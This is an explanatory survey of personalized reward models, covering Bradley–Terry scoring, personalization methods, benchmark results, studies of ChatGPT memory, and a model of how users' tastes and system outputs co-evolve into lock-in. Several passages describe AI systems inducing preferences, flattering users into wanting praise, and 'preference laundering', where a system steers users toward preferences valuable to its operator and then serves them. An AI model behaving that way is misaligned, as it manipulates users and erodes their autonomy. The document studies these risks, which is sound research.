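# Personalized reward models and the preferences AI systems induce in their users

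## What is a personalized reward model, and what does it learn from?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good an AI system's response is. Developers train it on human judgments, most often choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then use its scores in place of a human judge's, either to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several drafts it has produced. Training a chatbot on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard step in making large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT. A personalized reward model can score the same answer differently for different users, whereas an ordinary one gives it the same score whoever asked. The information about each user comes mostly from that person's past interactions with an AI system, such as choices between replies, ratings,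 and old conversations.

People's tastes change while they use a system, sometimes because of it, which makes their choices a difficult source to learn from. Someone who spends months with an assistant that praises everything may come to want praise. A reward model trained on that person's recent choices will learn to favor praise, and the assistant will give more of it, even though it helped create the preference. This raises the empirical question of how large the effect is in practice and the partly philosophical question of whether a system should keep serving a preference it created. Both questions depend on what exactly a reward model learns from a person's choices.

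### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A user sends a prompt x and sees two answers, A and B. The model gives them the scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), and the probability that the user chooses A depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has no meaning by itself.

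*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. A language model converts the prompt and an answer into a vector (a long list of numbers), and one further layer turns the vector into a score. Training then adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the recorded choices. This penalty is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher and close to zero when it scores the chosen answer much higher. Minimizing it makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model.

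A writer sends drafts to an assistant and each time chooses between an encouraging reply and a critical one. At first the writer picks each style 5 times in 10. If p is the share of choices that go to encouragement, the best-fitting gap is d = ln(p / (1 − p)), which for 5 in 10 is ln 1 = 0. Three months later the writer picks encouragement 8 times in 10. The gap is now ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39, and an assistant that follows the refitted model will encourage more than it did. Ten choices are a small sample, and a writer with no preference would pick encouragement eight or more times in about one of every 18 such runs. If the proportions held over many more drafts, chance would not explain the change, but we would still need to work out what the 1.39 means.

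### Averages and individuals

This writer's choices would have little effect on an ordinary reward model, because developers usually pool choices from a great many people. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analyzed the simplest case, where several people have judged the same two answers, A and B. They proved that the best-fitting shared model gives A a probability of being preferred equal to the share of those people who chose it. They also proved that a minority's true preference lies further from the pooled estimate than the majority's does, and that the minority's distance grows with the size of the majority.

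The fullest recent argument against this arrangement is a position paper by Gârbacea (2026), *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. In one of its examples, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the shared reward for direct answers is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.41, so a system that always sends the higher-scoring answer will be direct with everyone. A user in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets answers that fit poorly on all three. Gârbacea adds that the raters come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated populations, so their votes are not a fair sample of the users. In response to the objection that society needs AI systems to keep common standards, Gârbacea proposes that style, tone and level of detail may vary between users, but not factual accuracy or safety.

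Experiments support the argument, and some support the objection too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. One dataset had eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model did poorly for this user, while a separate reward model trained only on that user's choices did well. But when they took a reward model that performed well on safety and reasoning tests and tuned it to individual preferences, its results on those tests fell by up to 20%. On a third dataset, of human judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, people disagreed so little that personalization gained almost nothing. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, one that helps some users and harms none. That claim is too strong on this evidence, at least until someone finds a way to hold the universal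 part fixed.

### Making the score depend on the user

Personalizing a reward model changes its formula only slightly. The score r(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x becomes r(x, y | z), where z is whatever information the system has about the user, and the form of the training penalty stays the same. Methods differ in what they use as z.

The most literal approach is to train a separate reward model for each user. Dong and colleagues found that this worked well when each user supplied many choices, but most users supply few. Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, therefore learns one model for everybody plus a vector for each user, eᵤ = e₀ + oᵤ, where e₀ is common to all users and oᵤ is a personal offset. The model reads this vector as if it were an extra word at the start of the prompt. A new user has no offset yet, so the model uses e₀. In a test on Reddit summaries, with 23,292 comparisons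 from ten crowdworkers, the personalized model predicted 61.7% of the same workers' held-out choices, compared with 60.3% for a shared model. That result required a training loss that gave equal weight to the personal predictions and to predictions from the common part alone. When the loss included only the personal predictions, accuracy fell to 58.6%, below the shared model, probably because the offsets had fitted quirks of the sample.

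Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, further reduce how much must be learned about each user. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared base reward functions, so only the weights are personal, and ten responses from a user are enough to estimate them. Human evaluators preferred the resulting replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time.

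A written description of the user can replace the vector. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a language model first guesses why the user preferred one answer in each past pair. The method discards any guess that led to a wrong prediction and tests sets of the remaining explanations on held-out choices. It then writes a short persona from the set that predicts best and attaches a few informative past choices as examples. A second language model, acting as judge, reads the persona and examples before comparing new answers. The persona is a kind of preference memory, a stored record of the user's inferred preferences.

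Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of each user's preferences. A user often has only 5 to 15 recorded pairs, with no reasons given for the choices. The writer may have picked the encouraging reply for its warmth or because it had the better suggestion about the second paragraph. When they compared personas with users' own descriptions of what they wanted, the personas from the largest model matched the right user in 56% of cases, modestly above the 46 to 47% for a randomly drawn user.

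P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates a new persona for each situation, because the same person may want brevity while driving and something more expressive at leisure. It derives a weighted scoring rubric from the persona and scores the candidate answers against it. It can also repeat this process several times and average the scores, along with scores based on the histories of similar users.

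The simplest approach is to paste the user's past choices into the model's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested how much models learn from those choices by swapping the labels, so that every answer the user had chosen was marked as rejected and vice versa. Although the swapped history describes a person with the opposite tastes, about 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same. The models did use the history, since their accuracy on the training data collapsed without it, but they seem to have relied much more on cues such as the topics the user asked about than on which answers the user liked. To address this, Wang and colleagues encoded each past choice in a small set of user-specific weights inside the model, which raised accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

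### How well it works

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the answer the user chose higher than the other. Guessing gets 50%. Ryan and colleagues assembled a test from two public collections: Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, where people from many countries discuss values and controversial subjects with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues ran a range of methods on this test, all built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

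| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Shared Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Bradley–Terry model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring and similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The model in the third row has no information about who is asking, yet when trained on enough choices from the same population, it beats a judge that is given a persona. P-GenRM's basic version leads it by only 5.5 points on one collection and two on the other. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) got a worse result for personalization on PRISM with a smaller model. The shared reward model reached 77.9%, and all seven personalized methods scored lower.

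*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with a similar name, tries to isolate the personal element. It uses 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For every question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. The best reward model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, peaked at 75.94% accuracy. When given the user's list, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the answers are easy to tell apart if you know what the user wants.

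The 75.94% accuracy comes from the main test, in which the models saw no user information, so it doesn't measure how well a model read the users. Ma and colleagues argue that the models still did better than chance because much of what one person wants from an answer is what anybody would want. The raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, which may have made the choice easier. Adding a profile of the user's earlier questions made ordinary reward models less accurate. Their training had never included such material, and a record of past interests doesn't state what the user needs today. When a separate model first turned the profile into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above its level without the profile. Ma and colleagues also trained reward models to take a user description. The larger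 version was usually more accurate with the description, while the smaller one showed mixed results.

Higher accuracy may not produce better replies. Rezk and colleagues found that methods 20 points apart in accuracy steered a chatbot to almost identical output, and that for chatbots with three billion or more parameters, putting past examples in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models. This seems at odds with the label-swapping result, but perhaps examples convey a person's subjects and vocabulary well enough to help with writing, even if the model largely misses which answer the person preferred. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for trained reward models, where giving each user a stranger's fitted parameters changed the quality of the selected text by at most 0.0008 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*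 (2026), reward models trained to judge personalized replies reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, although the human raters agreed only moderately with each other.

Users also differ in how much information they give a system. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), replies that drew on a user profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users and 39.5% for silent ones.

So present-day personalized reward models are imprecise, and they will miss many of the preferences users have, whether or not the AI system produced them. This is only limited reassurance, because developers are working hard to make the models more accurate. A more accurate model would detect the writer's new taste for encouragement faster and act on it more reliably.

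### Where a preference came from

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this problem. A model that predicted all of the writer's choices would have 100% accuracy and the same Bradley–Terry penalty whether the writer's taste for encouragement came from their own experience or from three months with an effusive assistant.

The distinction matters more as training data come from deployed systems. The method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) learns from users' ordinary conversations, using each person's long-term history and turn-by-turn reactions. Gârbacea recommends this kind of continuous learning because people's preferences evolve, and describes the main challenge as telling stable signal from passing noise. But a taste that the assistant has cultivated can also be stable, so checking for stability would not screen it out.

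In the same paper, Gârbacea warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves its users toward preferences that are commercially or politically valuable to its operator, then satisfies those preferences as if they were the users' own. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, and Gârbacea considers the risk manageable, partly by letting users inspect and correct their profiles. Inspection is a weaker safeguard here than it sounds. If the writer's profile reads "prefers encouragement", the writer will agree, because by now it is true. An assistant could also have the same effect on the writer by accident, if it happened to lead with praise for a few weeks.

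The writer's taste might have shifted for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a run of rejections from editors or a new job with harsh colleagues. The number might also have changed while the writer's taste stayed the same, if the assistant's encouraging replies had become more useful than its critical ones. Preference drift is any change in a user's preferences over time, whatever its cause. An induced preference is one that the user would not have, or would hold less strongly, if the system had behaved differently, so calling a preference induced means comparing it with what the user would otherwise have preferred.

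In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) formalize this comparison for recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a user's feed. They treat a user's preferences at a given moment as depending on the policy, the rule the system has been using to choose what to show. The induced part of a preference is the difference between what the user wants after using the system under its actual policy and what the same user would have wanted under a different one.

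Suppose that after the same three months with an assistant that offered both styles equally often and equally well, the writer would have chosen encouragement 6 times in 10. That is a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41, so 0.41 of the 1.39 is drift that would have happened anyway, and the remaining 0.98 is induced. If the writer would have chosen encouragement 8 times in 10 with the even-handed assistant too, the preference has still drifted by 1.39, but none of that change is induced. An assistant can also have an effect when the record shows no drift. If the writer still picks each style 5 times in 10, but with the even-handed assistant would have gained confidence and come to choose criticism 8 times in 10, the assistant has made a difference of 1.39.

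The answer depends on which alternative one picks. Carroll and colleagues consider comparing with the user's initial preferences, but call this crude because it would treat every change of mind as suspect. They prefer to compare with how the user's tastes would develop under a recommender that shows items at random, which approximates having no recommender. The equivalent for a writing assistant is less clear, because random replies would be useless and having no assistant would change the user's life in other ways. Calling a preference "induced" also doesn't imply that it is good or bad. Good teachers induce preferences too, and philosophers have long argued over adaptive preferences, which people fit to the options they have had.

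A practical obstacle comes before any of that, because the choice record contains the 1.39 but not the 0.41. The writer lived through those three months once, with one assistant, so the 0.41 has to come from an experiment with comparable users or a model of how tastes like this one change.

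## How does a system's own behaviour get into the preferences it learns?

The writer's 1.39 may not measure a taste, although we assume it does when we split it into an induced part and a part that would have arisen anyway. A person's choice between two replies also depends on how good each reply is, how the assistant presents them, and what the person has come to believe about their usefulness. The assistant affects all of these, so its behaviour can influence the reward model without changing what the writer wants.

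### Five histories behind the same ten choices

At least five different histories could explain how the writer went from picking each style 5 times in 10 to picking one of them 8 times in 10.

The assistant may have paired its replies unevenly. Suppose it drafts several replies in each style and shows the writer one of each. Its ranking step, tuned on other users who like praise, selects the best encouraging draft but chooses almost arbitrarily among the critical ones, so the writer never sees the good critical drafts. The writer doesn't care about style and picks the more useful reply, which is the encouraging one in 8 of the 10 comparisons.

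An assistant may lose the ability to write good criticism as it specializes. If its developers keep training it on replies that users accepted, its criticism can become vague, even though a writer using it would still welcome a sharp critique. Criticism may even disappear from some comparisons. Suppose the writer compares ten pairs of replies. In six pairs both replies are encouraging, and in the other four the writer chooses encouragement and criticism equally often. The writer then chooses encouragement 6 + 2 = 8 times without any change in taste, and a log that keeps only the chosen replies will look like evidence of a strong preference. Uneven pairing and specialization both produce exposure bias, the distortion that arises because users can react only to what a system shows them.

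The writer's taste may really have changed. The two replies are equally good, but the writer has come to dislike reading criticism and would now choose encouragement even when criticism would help the story more.

Alternatively, the writer has learned something. They still want to finish better stories, but they have noticed that they finish the drafts the assistant encouraged and abandon the ones it criticized. Their belief about what helps has changed, and it would change back if they met a better critic. Whether to call the new preference induced depends on what the assistant is compared with. If the criticism failed because this assistant wrote it badly, the writer would have learned something different from an assistant that wrote it well.

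Finally, the system's own notes may have affected the choices it learns from. One bad evening, the writer asks the assistant to go easy on a draft. The assistant stores "prefers encouragement" and from then on shows a full encouraging reply above a short critical one. The writer, often in a hurry, takes the top reply 8 times in 10. When the system next reviews the record, it finds eight choices that seem to confirm the note. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect the data it next learns from.

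### Why the log can't separate them

Suppose for simplicity that each influence is equally strong in all ten comparisons, and that each comparison offers one reply of each style. The gap that the Bradley–Terry formula fits is then a sum:

1.39 = liking for encouragement + belief that encouragement helps + difference in quality between the two replies + effect of presentation

If the writer's taste changed, the first term is 1.39 and the others are zero. If the writer learned, the second term is 1.39. If the cause was uneven pairing or specialization, the third term is 1.39, and if it was the stored note, the fourth is. Any combination of the four terms that adds up to 1.39 fits the log equally well. More choices of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it among the terms, because the log gives one equation for four unknowns.

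*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants keep up with users whose preferences change. It describes a general version of the problem, in which nobody observes a user's preferences directly and the same conversation history can fit several different sequences of preferences. Li and colleagues conclude that real conversations can't establish which reply was right, so they generate artificial users instead.

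Facts from outside the log would help.

| History | Source of the gap | A fact that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven pairing | Stronger encouraging replies on show | Equally good critical drafts that the assistant never displayed |
| Specialization | Critical replies that got worse | Blind ratings of old and new critical replies to the same story |
| Changed taste | Liking for encouragement itself | The writer still picks it when both replies are equally useful and equally prominent |
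| Learning | Belief that encouragement helps | The writer's own reasons, or a return to criticism once it proves useful |
| Stored note | Order and prominence | The date and origin of the note, and the writer's choices with the note switched off |

A company may already have some of this information, such as the discarded drafts and the history of the memory file, but getting the rest requires asking the writer or running an experiment. Even confirming that the writer's taste changed would not show how much of the change the assistant induced.

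### Notes that systems write about their users

Outsiders can examine the notes a system stores about its users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 ChatGPT users who requested their own data under European data-protection law and donated it. The data included 2,050 memory entries, short notes such as "User likes Nirvana" that ChatGPT had saved for use in later conversations. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words like "remember", "store" and "forget". They found such a request for 84 entries, or 4%, so the system created the other 96% unprompted. The search would miss requests in unusual words, but it would have to miss a great many for users to have requested most of the entries.

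Two larger analyses also found that few entries were requested. Garimella found signs of a request in only 0.6% of 12,112 entries from 766 users (*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*). Zaman and Hoque found that over 95% of entries were unrequested in data from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 2026). Both analyses appear to use the same donated archive, so together they amount to one replication.

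Most of these unrequested entries were accurate. When Dash and colleagues had a language model check them against the users' conversations and earlier memories, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One entry it rated as weakly supported was "User likes Nirvana", from a user who had written "Give me bands like Nirvana". That user probably does like Nirvana, but inferring a standing preference from a single request would also turn "go easy on this draft" into "prefers encouragement". Zaman and Hoque observed a similar problem in health entries, where ChatGPT recorded temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits.

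Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may also influence later ones. They measured what share of the words in a memory also appeared in the material the system could have drawn on. It was 47% for the user's latest message alone and 63% for all the user's messages in that conversation. Adding memories from the same conversation raised it to 70%, and adding memories from earlier conversations raised it to 84%. This evidence is only suggestive, because memories share stock words like "user" and "prefers", and adding any text to the comparison can only increase the overlap.

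OpenAI has since changed the feature, so the 96% applies to the original version. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, that version relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something, which is hard to reconcile with the 96%. The new version automatically synthesizes memories in the background from many past chats, and users can read and correct a summary. Because chats contain the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, a summary of them could pick up a tone or interest that the assistant introduced.

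A stored note can distort later choices only if it changes what the user sees. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes a direct test of this. In the four days up to the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. Each user asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much two answers differ when memory plays no part. Without being told which answers were personalized, two AI judges rated each one from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side).

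The gap between memory-on and memory-off answers was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two memory-off answers, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, even though the researchers never told ChatGPT anyone's party. ChatGPT gave only 2 open voting recommendations in 576 answers to questions that asked for one. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

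The Center for Information Technology Policy calls these results preliminary, and the effects are small. But the audit compared answers with memory on and off for the same person, which is a strong design, and it shows that stored information changes the answers people get in a deployed product. It did not test whether those answers changed anyone's politics. Users would have trouble noticing a difference of a tenth of a point, so they would have little reason to correct the memory behind it.

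People don't reliably prefer replies that use memory, either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared replies written with and without access to a user's memories. Under ordinary instructions, annotators preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of cases and the one without in 41.9%, and judged the rest about equal. When the system was instructed to personalize more aggressively, they preferred the reply without memory in 49.3% of cases. The results varied by system, with memory ahead for GPT and Claude and behind for Gemini. In everyday use, someone with memory switched on sees only the reply that used it. The log therefore contains no comparison with a reply written without the stored note, which is another example of exposure bias.

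### Asking as an influence

A system could ask users what they want instead of inferring it, but the way it asks also affects the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set out to use this effect. Reward learning needs a preference model, an assumption about how people turn what they want into choices. Researchers have usually looked for a more accurate assumption, but this team tried to get people to choose the way the model assumes they do.

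Volunteers learned a game in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points depending on the objects and terrain it meets, then compared pairs of short clips of play. Under the partial return model of preferences, people favor the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. Under the regret model, they favor the clip whose moves are closer to the best possible play, even if the vehicle earns fewer points.

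In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, while 42 others saw neither. Nobody told the volunteers to use the number, but in both groups that saw one, choices moved toward it by a statistically significant amount. The second experiment trained people to calculate one of the quantities and choose by it, with ten people in each group, and both groups' choices again moved toward the quantity they had learned. When the researchers then tested trained people in an unfamiliar game, the training did not carry over for one of the two models, possibly because it had tired them. The third experiment changed only the wording of the question. Choices shifted in the intended direction, but the shift was significant only for certain preference models in certain settings.

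The scoring rules were the same for everyone, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they meant to change how people express a preference, not their underlying goal. So the experiments show that the same goal can produce different recorded choices, depending on the interface. Asking someone with no settled view may also cause them to form one, but a game with fixed scoring rules can't test for that.

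The writer's assistant might ask "Which reply do you prefer?" in January and "Which reply will improve the story?" in April. The reward model would treat any difference between the two sets of answers as a change in the writer. Better wording doesn't fully solve this, because there may be no neutral question. Getting people to answer as the model assumes doesn't always help either. In the game, reward functions learned from the people trained on partial return led to comparatively poor play.

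People can also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. A writer who knows that the assistant learns from every choice might pick the critical reply on a day when they would rather have praise, so that the assistant keeps offering criticism.

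### Tracking a change without asking what caused it

Developers know that preferences change, and several projects from 2026 try to track these changes. Their designs make an assumption about what causes them.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a framework in which an agent keeps a written memory for each user. When an instruction is unclear and the memory doesn't settle it, the agent asks before acting. If it then gets something wrong, the user corrects it and the agent revises the memory. In the paper's example, Kate's agent serves tea because she once said she prefers tea when sleepy. She now wants coffee and says so, and the agent updates its memory.

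The mathematics assumes that the user's hidden preferences switch at most K times over T rounds. An agent that never uses corrections makes a number of mistakes proportional to T, because it cannot notice a switch. An agent that updates after its first error makes at most one mistake per switch, as long as the instructions are otherwise clear. For a user who switches three times in 1,000 rounds, it makes at most three mistakes.

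This setup does not connect a switch in preferences to the agent's earlier actions. Preferences can change at any time, and the agent only has to notice. An action counts as an error if it doesn't match what the user wants at that moment. An agent that led Kate to want coffee and then served it would therefore have the same perfect record as one that found out she had come to want it on her own.

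HorizonBench explicitly models what causes preferences to change, but the cause is always a life event. Its generator simulates six months of conversations for each of 360 users, and each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. For example, a user who becomes a chief executive may go from enjoying Socratic discussion to wanting direct advice. The simulated assistant has a personality, which can affect when the two talk, but its replies never change what the user prefers.

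To set the 15%, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate related preferences before and after planned experiences. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. This is evidence that ordinary preferences can shift within a couple of weeks. The 17.5% includes shifts from any cause, so it would also include those caused by a chatbot's advice.

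Each question in the resulting test offers five replies, one of which fits the user's current preference. The best of 25 models got only 52.8% right, and all of them chose the reply that fit the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. These models could evidently use the new preference when told about it, but they often failed to infer it from the event.

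*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) comes closer to the problem of exposure. Its method chooses among replies from 21 language models and receives a rating only for the reply it shows. It therefore has to try replies whose ratings are uncertain to learn whether the user likes them. For each user, it keeps a running average of its prediction errors, with a 70% weight on the latest error. When an error is larger than usual, the method raises its uncertainty estimate for the features of that reply and explores those features more, while keeping what it has learned about everything else. If a user's preference about length reverses, for example, the method can relearn it without relearning the user's preference about formality.

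The running average responds to a shift within one interaction. In an experiment with data from 1,500 people, PEARL did 4 points better than a method that always picks the reply with the highest predicted rating when preferences changed moderately, and about equally well when they were stable. The researchers imposed these changes, so here too the system's choices could not cause them.

PEARL's exploration could help with uneven pairing, since it would sometimes show the writer a reply that the current model ranks low. But PEARL explores in response to prediction errors. Suppose the model already predicts that the writer likes encouragement, and a steady supply of encouragement slowly makes this true. The errors then shrink and PEARL explores less, so it would not detect a change that it caused in the direction of its own predictions.

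None of the three projects lets the assistant cause the change it has to track. This is a reasonable simplification for measuring how well a system keeps up, but the results can't show that keeping up is always good for the user. In the earlier case, 0.41 of the writer's 1.39 would have arisen anyway, and the assistant induced the other 0.98. After three updates, a slow tracker that closes 20% of the remaining distance each time will have reached 0.68, of which 0.48 is induced. A fast one that closes 80% will have reached 1.38, of which 0.97 is induced. The fast tracker adapts sooner to both the writer's independent change of taste and the assistant's own influence, by the same factor. It then starts acting on that influence earlier, which matters more once the system learns repeatedly from users it has already changed.

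### Are corrections better evidence?

A correction seems more informative than a choice, because the user says what is wrong instead of picking from the options given. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. For each past conversation, the method subtracts the language model's internal representation of its first reply from its representation of a reply it gave after the user asked for changes, such as "make it shorter". It averages these differences over all of a user's conversations, scales the result, and adds it to the model's internal state when the model answers a new question.

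The method depends on what the paper calls the implicit-preference hypothesis. The paper acknowledges that a single correction may reflect a change of topic, a factual error or a failed revision, and that a user's goals may change. The hypothesis is that these factors vary from one conversation to the next, so averaging across conversations leaves a stable part that reflects how the user wants replies to change.

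The test used 40 simulated users, each played by a language model working from a public LinkedIn profile. Another model judged the replies with access to the same profile. The best version raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a lead that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. The corrections clearly contained information that helped on new topics. But each simulated user's profile stayed fixed, so the test could not show whether the method distinguishes a lasting preference from one the assistant had caused.

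A correction is also relative to the assistant's behaviour, since "be gentler" means gentler than the reply the writer has just read. If the assistant is harsh by default, a writer who wants balanced feedback will ask for gentleness in conversation after conversation, and averaging will preserve that request because it recurs. If the resulting adjustment is added to a later version of the assistant that is already gentle, the feedback will be gentler than the writer wants. The recurring request reflects the gap between the writer's wishes and the assistant's habits, so recurrence alone doesn't show which of the two is stable.

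Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues partly address this by comparing each user's own adjustment with adjustments taken from other users. The user's own adjustment worked better, so a flaw in the assistant that every user sees can't explain the whole gain. Memory weakens this control in a deployed product, because each user then meets a somewhat different assistant. If a stored note makes the writer's assistant praise too much, the writer may spend weeks asking it to be more critical. The system could then record a lasting preference for criticism, even though the writer only wanted less praise than the note was producing.

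## What happens when the reward model is refitted on users it has already influenced?

Developers refit a deployed assistant's reward model many times, each time on choices from a writer who has spent weeks using the previous version. If each round moves the writer's taste slightly toward what the assistant produces, the effects might fade, level off, or compound. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this with a mathematical model in which the system and the user's taste change together.

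### The two updates

The system produces several kinds of output, and pₜ(x) is the share of kind x in round t. A vector φ(x) of length 1 represents the features of x that matter to taste, such as tone or topic, and a vector wₜ of length at most 1 represents the user's taste in round t. The user's score for an output is r(x) = wₜ · φ(x), which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two vectors point the same way.

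In each round the user sees K outputs and selects one. The chance of selecting a given output is proportional to e^(τ·r(x)), where τ is the sharpness of choice. At τ near 0 the user picks almost at random, and at a high τ nearly always takes the best. With K = 2 and τ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The system then retrains on the selections:

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · pₜ(x) · H(x)

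Here η is the fraction of the training data that users selected from the system's own outputs. The rest is reference data, which comes from outside the system and has a fixed distribution p_ref. Selection multiplies the share of x by H(x). For very large K, H(x) equals e^(τ·r(x)) divided by its average over the system's current outputs, so high-scoring outputs gain share.

Taste moves last:

wₜ₊₁ = Proj[(1 − β) · wₜ + β · φ̄(pₜ₊₁)]

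φ̄(pₜ₊₁) is the average feature vector of the retrained system's output, and β is the adaptation rate. At β = 0.5 the new taste lies halfway between the old taste and the average of what the system now produces. Proj shortens the result to length 1 if it is longer, which never happens in the example below.

The model has no separate reward model, since the system trains directly on what users selected. This makes little difference for very large K, because RLHF at its optimum also multiplies each output's share by the exponential of its score, if the reward model is accurate and training penalizes departures from the previous version of the chatbot.

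### A writer with no preference

Suppose the assistant has two styles, with features (1, 0) for encouragement and (0, 1) for criticism. The writer starts indifferent, with taste (0.5, 0.5), and 55% of the replies happen to be encouraging. Let η = 1, so all training data come from the writer's selections. Let K be very large, τ = 1 and β = 0.5.

In round 1 the writer favors neither style, so the selected replies have the same mix as those offered, and the share of encouraging replies stays at 55%. But the writer's taste moves halfway toward that mix, to (0.525, 0.475), a gap of 0.05 in favor of encouragement. In round 2 the odds of an encouraging reply, 55/45 or 1.222, grow by a factor of e^0.05 to 1.285, a share of 56.2%. The taste gap becomes half of 0.05 plus half of (0.562 − 0.438), or about 0.087. In round 3 the odds grow by a factor of e^0.087 to 1.402, a share of 58.4%.

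| Round | Encouraging replies | Taste gap toward encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 58.4% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 61.4% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 70.8% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 84.0% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 94.8% | 0.79 |
| 12 | 99.0% | 0.92 |

After twelve rounds, the writer strongly prefers encouragement, and the assistant offers almost nothing else. A reward model fitted at this point would predict the writer's choices well.

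The outcome depends on the starting mix of replies, not on anything about the writer. If 45% of the first replies had been encouraging, the table would show the same rise for criticism. At exactly 50% the mix would stay the same, but this balance is unstable because a small lead grows by up to 39% per round. A start at 50.5% therefore leads to the same result as a start at 55%, about seven rounds later. The initial imbalance could come from something as minor as a ranking step tuned on other people. By the definition of an induced preference, the writer's whole taste is induced, since a different starting mix would have given the same person the opposite taste.

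The initial mix of replies can override a writer's weak existing preference. Suppose a writer starts with a taste gap of 0.12 toward criticism, enough to choose it in 53% of head-to-head comparisons. If 55% of the initial replies are encouraging, this writer still ends up wanting encouragement, while a writer who starts with a gap of 0.13 ends up wanting criticism. Smaller choice sets make selection weaker, so a small lead grows by only about a fifth per round when the writer chooses between pairs. They also give the initial mix more influence. With pairs, even the writer with a gap of 0.13 ends up wanting encouragement, because the writer's taste changes before their choices have changed the mix much.

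### Lock-in, and how much outside data prevents it

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, a mix of outputs can persist only if the user scores everything in it equally. In this case, there is also an equilibrium for every output in which the system produces only that output and the user's taste matches it exactly. They also prove that a system that starts close enough to one of these equilibria converges to it, provided that no other output has identical features.

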